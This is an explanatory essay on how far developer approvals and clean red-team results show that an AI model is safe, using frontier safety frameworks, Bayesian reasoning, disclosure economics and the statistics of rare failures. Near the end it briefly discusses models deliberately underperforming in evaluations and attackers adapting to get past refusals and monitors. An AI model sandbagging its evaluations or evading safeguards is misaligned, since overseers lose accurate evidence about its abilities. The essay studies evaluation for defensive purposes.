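# How much a developer's or red team's approval shows that an AI system is safe to deploy

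## Who approves an AI system for deployment, and what does the approval say?

Companies that build advanced AI models largely decide for themselves, before each release, whether the model is safe enough to use. They usually test it first, and often ask a group of people, called a red team, to try to make it fail or misbehave. An approval, or sign-off, is a record by a named person or body that the model may be deployed, meaning put into use. Deployment can be external, when the public gets access, or internal, when the developer's own staff start working with the model.

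Most people learn of an approval from outside the company. A hospital manager, a legislator or a journalist hears that OpenAI or Google has cleared a model, and may also read the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. What an outsider should conclude about the model's safety, from the approval alone or with the system card, depends partly on what the approver had to decide, which differs between companies.

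The developers wrote the rules for these decisions themselves. After the AI Seoul Summit, a 2024 meeting of governments and companies, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks a company tests for, which safeguards it applies in response and who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

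### From training to release

OpenAI's procedure is a useful example because the company has published it in detail. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. During internal deployment, they test its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitor it closely. For external deployment, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale.

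OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps for deciding whether to deploy a model. OpenAI tracks three areas for severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing such harm, and "Critical" when it introduces a qualitatively new way.

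After a new model finishes training, OpenAI staff first run automated evaluations. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools. This effort to bring out a model's full abilities is called elicitation. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI.

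The group can conclude that the model stays below the thresholds and recommend nothing more. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which is slower and more expensive work such as red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. If the model has reached the High threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report describing how the harm could happen, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. Red teams also test the refusals and the monitoring by attacking them. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stricter conditions, and the company's leadership decides.

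By 18 August 2026, OpenAI had determined that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September) that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and continued preparing the release.

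An approval can depend heavily on tests of an earlier model. OpenAI applies the framework when a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that no existing Safeguards Report covers. If OpenAI derives a model from one below the High threshold, by fine-tuning or otherwise, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair. It can also decide without the group taking part, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

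The board can reverse that person's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand information. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) went further, saying that the committee can delay a release over unresolved safety concerns. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, they also required its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes.

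It is hard to say how settled this arrangement was in late 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has a team that assesses catastrophic risk. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, and OpenAI says the team remains. In August, two weeks before placing Astra at the Critical level, the company also said it was rewriting the framework. In 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

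Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, staff experts draft a Risk Report, which is the company's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Colleagues look for weak points in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or deploy. Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the shareholders. Since April 2026, the Trust has also had the power to call for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026).

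Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every model. It separately analyses any public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments.

Under the 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" goes to general release only after a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) Several internal councils can serve as that body. Unlike OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's does not identify a single officer who accepts the remaining risk.

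### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's approval used to include a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could qualify if its abilities were far enough below the listed thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the next level of safeguards in place. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place immediately, it promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

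Under Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer makes this commitment unilaterally. It argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of others and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to following the industry list if other developers do not.

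Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. First, if it has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it can do the same. In other circumstances it has no duty to pause, though it says it would strongly consider doing so, and a revision in April made explicit that it is free to.

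The case for the change is strongest where rivals are close behind and less careful, a situation that Anthropic says "has not yet arisen". But the change makes an approval harder to interpret. Under the old rule, approval meant that the absolute level of risk was acceptable by the company's own standard. Now it can mean that the risk is high but that other developers' models would impose much of it anyway, an argument known as marginal risk analysis. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. The research institute GovAI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic can in this way signal that it finds industry-wide risk unacceptably high and still proceed. Outsiders therefore learn less than before from the approval alone, though they learn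 more if they read the reports.

OpenAI allows itself a similar but narrower exception. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces this, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer.

### Four things that "signed off" can mean

An approval may mean only that the developer ran its tests. Similarly, the outside review that Anthropic commissions roughly once a year checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. But a developer can run its tests weakly. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk that it had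 badly underestimated the models to be low.

A sign-off can also mean that the model crossed no threshold on the developer's list. This is more informative because it is a claim about the model itself, but it covers only what is on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and handles it under other policies. An accident that kills a few hundred people falls short of that framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Deciding whether a model crossed a threshold also takes judgment beyond test scores. OpenAI calls its finding a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below one of its thresholds for automating AI research, it added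 that confidently ruling out that level of capability was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

This second kind of assurance was not available for Astra in cybersecurity, because the model had crossed the highest threshold there. Approval of such a model has to mean that the risk remaining with the safeguards on is acceptable. That depends partly on how likely and how bad the harm would be, given the refusals, the monitoring and the limits on access, and partly on a value judgement that no test can supply. Two engineers could agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a year and still disagree about whether that is tolerable, and more red-teaming would not settle the disagreement. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but does not quantify "sufficiently". It does commit to documenting why it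 finds the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification, which gives a later reviewer something to check.

The sign-off may instead mean that the release is worth its risk. Anthropic explains in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the dangers. This kind of approval is very little evidence of safety, because a very useful model could be approved at a level of risk that would rule out a less useful one. Doctors prescribe chemotherapy on the same basis, even though it is harmful.

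Everyday phrasing does not separate these claims. In its summary of the 2025 framework, OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", where only the word "enough" expresses the value judgement.

### Why red teams report and do not approve

A red team normally reports findings, such as a prompt that got past the refusals, the hours it took to find, and the attempts that the monitor missed. OpenAI treats expert red-teaming as evidence for its Safety Advisory Group. The company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists red-teaming, internal testing and external collaborations among its evaluation methods.

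This division of labour makes sense because the testers have seen particular versions of the system for a limited time, with the access that the developer gave them. They know which of their attacks worked, but they may not know how many people will use the model or what monitoring will run behind it, and they will not be responsible if the release goes wrong. "The red team approved it" usually means that the red team reported its findings and somebody else read the report and approved the release.

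It also matters who employs the testers. The developer's own staff know the system best, but the company that wants to release it pays them. A developer can truthfully call contractors external, but it pays them too and can decline to hire them again. An independent evaluator chooses its own methods, and its income and survival do not depend on a favourable finding. Anthropic sets a similar standard for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who may not, for instance, have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with people there. However, it commits to a full review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report both covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and withholds information that a reader would need to judge the risk. When suitable third parties are available, OpenAI uses them if it decides that a deployment warrants it.

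The public never sees much of this. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each tracked area and its reasoning for the decision, with redactions where it thinks necessary. Its employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but OpenAI doesn't offer this to outsiders, so someone reading the system card may not find out whether the chief executive followed the group's advice.

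## How far should an approval change one's belief that a system is safe?

An approval is evidence that a system is safe only if the approver would have been less likely to approve an unsafe one. If a company's leadership would release any model, its decision to release this one is not evidence of safety. Most approvers are presumably more careful than that but still make mistakes. For them, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the amount by which an approval should change one's belief that the system is safe.

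### Lenient and strict approvers

Suppose a hospital manager believes, before hearing of any approval, that a new model has a 90% chance of being safe, meaning that its risk of causing severe harm is below some agreed level. Imagine 1,000 models like it, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. (These figures and all later ones about AI approvals are invented.) A lenient approver who passes 98% of the safe models and 70% of the unsafe ones would approve 882 safe models and 70 unsafe ones. About 92.6% of those 952 approved models are safe, so the approval should raise the manager's estimate only slightly.

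Suppose a strict approver passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Out of 900 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, the approver passes 810 safe and 10 unsafe, so about 98.8% of the approved models are safe. Approval therefore lowers the manager's estimate of the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 1.2%.

There is a shortcut that avoids counting models. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an approval is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. It is 98/70, or 1.4, for the lenient approver and 90/10, or 9, for the strict one. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

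odds of safety after the approval = odds before the approval × likelihood ratio

A 90% chance is the same as odds of 9 to 1. Approval by the lenient approver raises the odds to 12.6 to 1, and approval by the strict one raises them to 81 to 1.

| | Lenient approver | Strict approver |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models approved, of 900 | 882 | 810 |
| Unsafe models approved, of 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.4 | 9 |
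| Chance that an approved model is safe | 92.6% | 98.8% |
| Chance that a refused model is unsafe | 62.5% | 50% |

When an approver rarely refuses, their approval is weak evidence that a model is safe, but their refusal is strong evidence that it is unsafe. The lenient approver turns down only 48 models, 18 safe and 30 unsafe, so a refusal raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to 62.5%. The strict approver turns down 90 safe and 90 unsafe models, so a refusal raises that chance only to 50%.

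The starting belief also matters. Someone who gives an unfamiliar kind of model only a 50% chance of being safe should raise that to about 58% after the lenient approval and to 90% after the strict one. Two people who agree about how good an approver is can therefore still disagree about whether to use the model, because they started with different beliefs.

The likelihood ratio also depends on what the approval means. A company can run its tests on an unsafe model as easily as on a safe one, so a sign-off that means only "we ran our tests" has a ratio close to 1. A sign-off that means only that the benefits justify the risk also has a low ratio.

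Outsiders rarely know how strict an approver is. An outsider who thinks the lenient and the strict approver equally likely should average their pass rates, which gives 94% for safe models and 40% for unsafe ones. An approval then raises the outsider's belief that a model is safe from 90% to about 95.5%. But a long run of approvals should make the outsider suspect leniency, because the lenient approver passes 95.2% of all models and the strict one passes 82%. After ten approvals in a row, if the outsider hasn't learned which of the ten models were unsafe, the chance that the approver is lenient has risen from 50% to about 82%. An eleventh approval then raises the belief that the eleventh model is safe from 90% to only about 93.6%.

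An approval can be weaker evidence of safety if the model could be resubmitted after a refusal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, can ask for more evidence about a model. If staff fix a fault before the next review, the group sees a safer model. But suppose they only run new tests, and the strict approver's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. An unsafe model then has a 10% chance of passing each time and about a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, while a safe model is almost certain to pass at least once. An outsider who hears only about the final approval should use a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 instead of 9.

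### Why a second approval may add nothing

Developers sometimes report that several teams, or a team and an outside firm, have approved a model. Suppose a second strict reviewer looks at the 820 models that the first one passed. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, 729 of the 810 safe models pass again but only one of the ten unsafe ones does, so belief that a model passed by both is safe rises to about 99.9%. If the second reviewer instead reads the same file and always agrees with the first, all 820 models pass again and belief stays at 98.8%, though an outsider would see two approvals in either case.

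A second approval is also weaker evidence when the reviewers are only partly independent. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half, two approvals raise belief that the system is safe to about 99.3%. The remaining doubt, about 0.7%, is five times what two fully independent reviewers would leave.

Two reviewers are independent in this sense only if, when a model is unsafe, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Reviewers who are honest, work for different organisations and never speak to each other can still fail this condition if they rely on the same flawed results. For example, Anthropic found that some of its early evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. All reviewers who relied on those results could have underestimated the models in the same way.

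Safety engineers have studied this problem in software. A British defence standard suggested supporting a safety claim with two separate "legs", a logical proof and a set of statistical tests. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe the intuition behind this as "two heads are better than one" in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a mathematical model in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* to find out how much a second leg adds.

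The claim in their model is that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. One leg of the argument is thousands of test runs without a failure, as judged by an "oracle", the procedure that decides whether the system did the right thing in each run. The other leg is a formal verification that the system matches its specification, which is worth little if the specification is wrong. Errors in the oracle and the specification tend to occur together, because people who have misunderstood what the system should do may get both wrong.

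In one example, each leg of the argument alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and both together left 4.5%. Simply multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. In another example, Littlewood and Wright assumed that the specification and the oracle each had an 80% chance of being correct, with a 10% chance that both were wrong (it would have been 4% if the two were independent). Testing alone left a 7.4% doubt, and adding verification reduced it only to 6.2%.

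The overlap between the legs can matter more than anything else about them. Littlewood and Wright also tried a version in which the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the verification never passes a flawed system if the specification is correct. The final doubt was 0.022% if the oracle was certain to be right whenever the specification was wrong, but 9.8%, over 400 times as much, if the oracle was certain to be wrong in those cases.

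They even found cases in which a second favorable result lowered confidence. In one, confidence in the claim started at 80%. Verification alone raised it to 96.6% and testing alone to 99.96%, but both together raised it to only 96.7%. The model assumes that any system will pass verification against a wrong specification, so a pass is some evidence that the specification is wrong. Since the specification and oracle tend to be wrong together, a pass also casts doubt on the test results. The chance that the specification and oracle were both wrong was 0.04% after testing alone and rose to 3.7% after verification was added.

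How often this happens in practice is unclear. Littlewood and Wright found the example by a numerical search, acknowledge that some of its numbers look unrealistic, and say they don't know whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs. But it is easy to see how the same thing could happen in AI. If a consultancy known for passing everything endorses a developer's tests, a reader may reasonably wonder why the developer chose it, and trust the original tests less than before.

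### What approval adds once the evidence is public

A reader who revises her belief because of the test results in a system card, and then again because the developer approved the model, may be counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the approver saw only the published results and followed a rule that anyone could apply, such as approving every model that scores below a set threshold. Given those results, the approval was certain whether or not the model was safe. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the approval should not change her belief any further.

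The approval adds information if the approver knows things that aren't in the card, such as what the monitoring logs contain or which engineers had misgivings, or if the approver is better than the reader at judging the published evidence. For instance, an experienced tester might notice that a low score on a hacking test came from a broken tool rather than a lack of ability.

How much an approver's unpublished evidence adds depends on how often it would have changed the decision. Suppose a reader is 97% confident that a model is safe after reading its card. The approver has also read unpublished logs, which would have led to a refusal for 20% of the unsafe models not ruled out by the card and 1% of the safe ones. The approval then raises the reader's confidence to about 97.6%.

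The more evidence a developer publishes, the less its approval matters, because readers can rely on the evidence instead. The approval adds the most information where the developer has redacted the most, which is also where outsiders are least able to check it.

### When the developer decides what to publish

The discussion so far has assumed an approver that makes mistakes but doesn't try to influence anyone. A developer that wants customers and regulators to accept its model also chooses which evidence they see. Economists have worked out how a sensible audience should interpret evidence selected this way.

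Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the customer buys more. He can conceal any of the data but can't misreport them, perhaps because the customer can check them or because the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom proved that if disclosure costs nothing and the customer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase, because the customer would treat silence as very bad news.

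Suppose an independent laboratory grades models for safety from 1 to 5, each grade is equally common, and developers can keep their grades secret. If nobody published, customers would assume the average, 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 publish. Customers then know that the remaining developers have a 3 or less and assume the average of those grades, 2, so developers with a 3 publish too. The average among the rest falls to 1.5, developers with a 2 publish, and customers conclude that any developer who still hasn't published has a 1.

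The same scepticism applies to vague statements. Milgrom points out that if a salesman says only that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the customer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. Similarly, if a system card reports that a score was below the danger threshold but doesn't give the score, a reader could infer that it wasn't far below.

This works only if the audience knows what there is to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it would not harm the business. His explanation is that investors may not know whether a manager has any such information. A silent manager could be hiding bad news or have no news at all, so investors can't punish managers who hide bad news without also punishing those who have nothing to report.

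In the grading example, suppose that only half of the developers had their model graded, and that nobody outside knows which half. Developers with a 1 or a 2 can now stay silent and pass for ungraded. Customers should treat a silent developer's model as worth about 2.6 on average, well above the 1 they would otherwise have assumed. Developers with a 3 or better still publish, since their grades beat that average.

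AI is closer to Dye's case than to Milgrom's when outsiders don't have a full list of the tests a developer ran. If a system card has no result for some danger, the developer may have disliked the result of a test or may never have run one. Neither is reassuring, but each calls for different questions. Publishing the list of tests before running them would help, because outsiders would then notice if a result was missing.

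Readers also have limited time. In a variation of Milgrom's model, the customer can take in only a fixed number of observations. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he presents. By this reasoning, someone who reads ten highlighted results out of a hundred should assume that the other ninety are no better than the weakest of the ten.

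### When the developer designs the test

Requiring developers to publish every result would not remove the problem. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must by law report the full outcome of his investigation and still gets far more convictions than there are guilty defendants. He does this by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness.

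The judge and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without an investigation she acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation she would convict 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

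A developer that designs its own tests is in a similar position. Suppose a government buyer starts with a 90% belief that a model is safe and accepts only models she considers at least 95% likely to be safe. Out of 1,000 models, a perfect test would pass the 900 safe ones. A test that also passes 47 of the 100 unsafe ones still leaves her belief just above 95% after each pass, so she accepts all 947. The developer gets nearly half of the unsafe models accepted while reporting every result truthfully. It could design such a test by choosing which attacks the red team tries, how long the team has and what counts as a failure.

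The buyer in this example knows how weak the test is. If she thought it was strict, she would be more confident that the system is safe than the result warrants.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, when such a test persuades the audience without making it certain, it only just does so, because a more rigorous test would give the sender fewer favourable results. They also prove that when the audience takes the action the sender likes least, it can be certain that this action is right. In their courtroom example, the judge never acquits a guilty defendant. This is an extreme form of the lenient approver, because its refusals are conclusive and its approvals are barely sufficient.

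An outsider can't infer what share of models are safe from the share a developer approves either, unless they know how the developer tested them. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) extends the example to a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. It points out that all of those convictions might come from investigations designed to maximise convictions, in which case half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones are guilty. Only 20% of defendants would then be guilty, compared with 40% if the investigations had been perfect.

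The theory doesn't show how far AI developers design tests with the verdict in mind. They also test to find faults they can fix, and a weak test is useless for that. But Kamenica and Gentzkow's result shows that honest and complete reporting isn't enough to rule the problem out.

### How can a layperson judge the approver?

These calculations need pass rates, which nobody publishes. Outsiders have to estimate them from what they can learn about the approver, and philosophers have asked when a layperson can do this rationally. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that a layperson who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking they are good. He is disagreeing with John Hardwig, who holds that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind.

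Goldman gives an example of how much facts about a speaker can matter. A man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone nearby describe the passing cars, and has some reason to believe the descriptions. He then opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. An outsider is in much the same position after learning that the person who approved a model saw only a short summary of the test results.

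Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree. One is the experts' arguments. A bare sign-off gives no arguments. A risk report or safety case gives many, but most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson can't tell whether they are true. One example is the premise that testers brought out a model's full abilities. A layperson can still follow the debate. If critics raise a specific flaw in the tests and the developer repeatedly has no answer, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that the critics know more. Goldman warns against relying on quick and polished replies, which may only show practice in debating. A bigger problem is that most sign-offs have no rival expert with similar access to argue the other side.

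A layperson can also ask how many other experts agree, but Goldman cautions that a guru may have many followers who believe whatever he believes, and that a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it. Agreement among a developer's own committees, or among commentators who have all read the same system card, may add as little evidence of safety as a second reviewer who always agrees with the first.

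Goldman's next ground for trusting an expert is what third parties think of the expert's competence, including formal credentials. The 2025 scoring of AI companies' safety frameworks is roughly this type of appraisal, but it covered written policies, and a company with a good policy can still make a bad decision under it. Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement, since authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and basic facts that the authorities accept. If a whole field underestimates some danger, well-qualified approvers will probably underestimate it too.

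The expert's interests and biases are easier for an outsider to see. The developer gains from releasing the model, and its staff depend on the developer for their pay. This gives reason to expect that more unsafe models will pass, which would lower the likelihood ratio. It also gives reason to put more weight on statements that go against the developer's interests. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold obliged it to strengthen its safeguards, so the finding is more believable than the opposite result would have been. However, a claim to have built a very capable model can also serve as advertising.

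The last item on Goldman's list is the expert's track record. It would be the most direct evidence if it were available, because pass rates are a kind of track record. It may be available for common failures, but when failures are rare and severe, an accident-free record is weak evidence of the approver's reliability. Suppose each unsafe model has a 5% chance of causing visible harm. After ten approvals, the strict approver has about a 99% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one has about a 96% chance.

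Using these grounds itself takes some expertise, such as the ability to recognise a relevant credential or notice that two apparently separate reviews drew on the same data. A journalist or legislator can do part of this, but often cannot tell whether the likelihood ratio is closer to 2 or to 9.

### Should outsiders trust insiders?

People at the developer know the system best. They can see training data, failed experiments and internal logs that outside testers may never see, and they can follow up a strange result for weeks. They also have reasons to avoid approving a dangerous system. Releasing one can bring lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation, and a catastrophe could harm the staff and their families like everyone else. A developer that expects to release many more models also has a reason to protect its reputation for honest approvals.

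However, the developer collects the revenue from a release and bears only part of the possible damage. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion but has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and the company would go bankrupt after losing $50 billion. The company's own expected loss is $1 billion, so it expects to profit from the release. The total expected damage is $10 billion, which would outweigh the benefits even if other people gained several billion dollars. Managers who understood the risk perfectly could still approve the release.

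Expressing both arguments as pass rates shows that the disagreement depends on how impartial the insider is. Suppose an impartial insider would pass 99% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones, while a less informed but disinterested outsider would pass 90% and 20%. The insider's approval is then much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of almost 20 against the outsider's 4.5. But if the insider recognises 95% of the unsafe models and, under pressure to release, approves half of those anyway, the insider's ratio falls to about 1.9. For someone who starts out 90% confident that a model is safe, the insider's approval would then raise that confidence to only 94.4%, while the outsider's would raise it to 97.6%.

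With these numbers, the outsider's approval is better evidence than the insider's if the insider approves more than about 18% of the models he recognises as unsafe. Studies of paid auditors in other industries offer some evidence on whether real approvers do this. Even an honest insider could approve that many by resolving doubtful cases in favour of release, and the previous section's examples of "holistic" and "subjective" judgments suggest that doubtful cases are common.

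How much trust an approval deserves probably depends on the kind of harm. If a model often gives wrong answers about drug doses, users will notice within weeks and the developer will lose business, so the developer's interests mostly match those of its users. An approval of the model's everyday reliability can therefore deserve a good deal of trust. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, customers can't observe it in advance, a lenient approver can keep a clean record for years, and most of the damage would fall on other people. Insiders' knowledge is still valuable for such risks, but outsiders have much less reason to assume that the approval reflects it.

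## What does it show when a red team finds nothing serious?

A developer that approves a model can often point to a red team that attacked it and found nothing serious. As with an approval, this is evidence of safety only if the team would probably have found something serious in an unsafe model. Statistical methods can estimate that probability for faults that arise by chance in ordinary use, but for deliberate attacks it depends mostly on who the testers were and what resources they had.

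### The rule of three

If testers run n tests and see no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. This assumes that each test has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n and lower when p is higher. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. The rule works when n is above about 30.

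Ten thousand clean tests therefore leave room for a failure rate of up to 0.03%. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The real number could be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 30,000. To show with the same confidence that the model fails less than once a day, the testers would need 300 million clean tests, which equals three days of use. Safety engineers have known about this problem for decades, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper on it by Littlewood and Strigini.

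The rule gives a limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't show how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur (2026), who works at a security vendor's research lab, calculates this with likelihood ratios in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, the safe model is about 14 times as likely to get through the test without a failure. A hospital manager who was 90% confident that the model is safe should then become over 99% confident. If the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the safe model is only 1.3 times as likely to do so, and the manager's confidence should rise to about 92%.

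Tests that find no faults can be good evidence that a model is free of common ones. Kaur finds that current test sets are several orders of magnitude too small to provide such evidence about rare, catastrophic faults.

### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that people may ask a model different things after release than testers did, and that failures may be more common among those queries. For example, a developer might test a model with short questions in English, while its customers upload long contracts in Polish.

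The number of independent tests can also be much smaller than it looks. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model, but from only 90 prompts, each repeated about 100 times. If all the answers in such a test were clean, the 0.03% limit on the failure rate would apply only to those 90 prompts. The test would count as just 90 trials for estimating how many other prompts might cause trouble, so that limit would be about 3%.

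Testers may also overlook failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If an AI grader misses half of a model's failures, the upper limit on the model's failure rate doubles to 6/n.

The biggest problem is that attackers adapt. They study each refusal and try something else rather than picking prompts at random, and once they find a method that works, they can reuse and share it. A model could pass all 10,000 test prompts and still fail almost every time against someone who knows the right method. Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses, as in the example above, is therefore a poor way to estimate this danger.

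Finally, the model or its safeguards may change after the test. A developer might loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless requests, or give the model access to new tools. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, asks to test a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release.

### What makes a clean result worth more

A skilled red team can provide strong evidence with far fewer attempts because it looks for failures. Kaur's example is a team that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If this team fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio in favor of safety is 9, as high as for the strict approver in the previous section. A fixed test set on which the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and the safe one half as often would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence.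 But if the team would break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, the ratio is only 1.5. How much a red team's failure shows therefore depends on how often it would break safe models as well as unsafe ones.

Readers seldom know these percentages, so they have to judge them from the test conditions. The time allowed is one of the easiest conditions to check. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra before release, one fewer than agreed. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

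Access matters because testers who see only the safeguarded version of a model can find out whether they can get past the safeguards, but not what the model could do for someone who did. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside testers in biology and cybersecurity tried models with and without safeguards. It also says that OpenAI let some testers read the models' written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming. Without such access, a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do.

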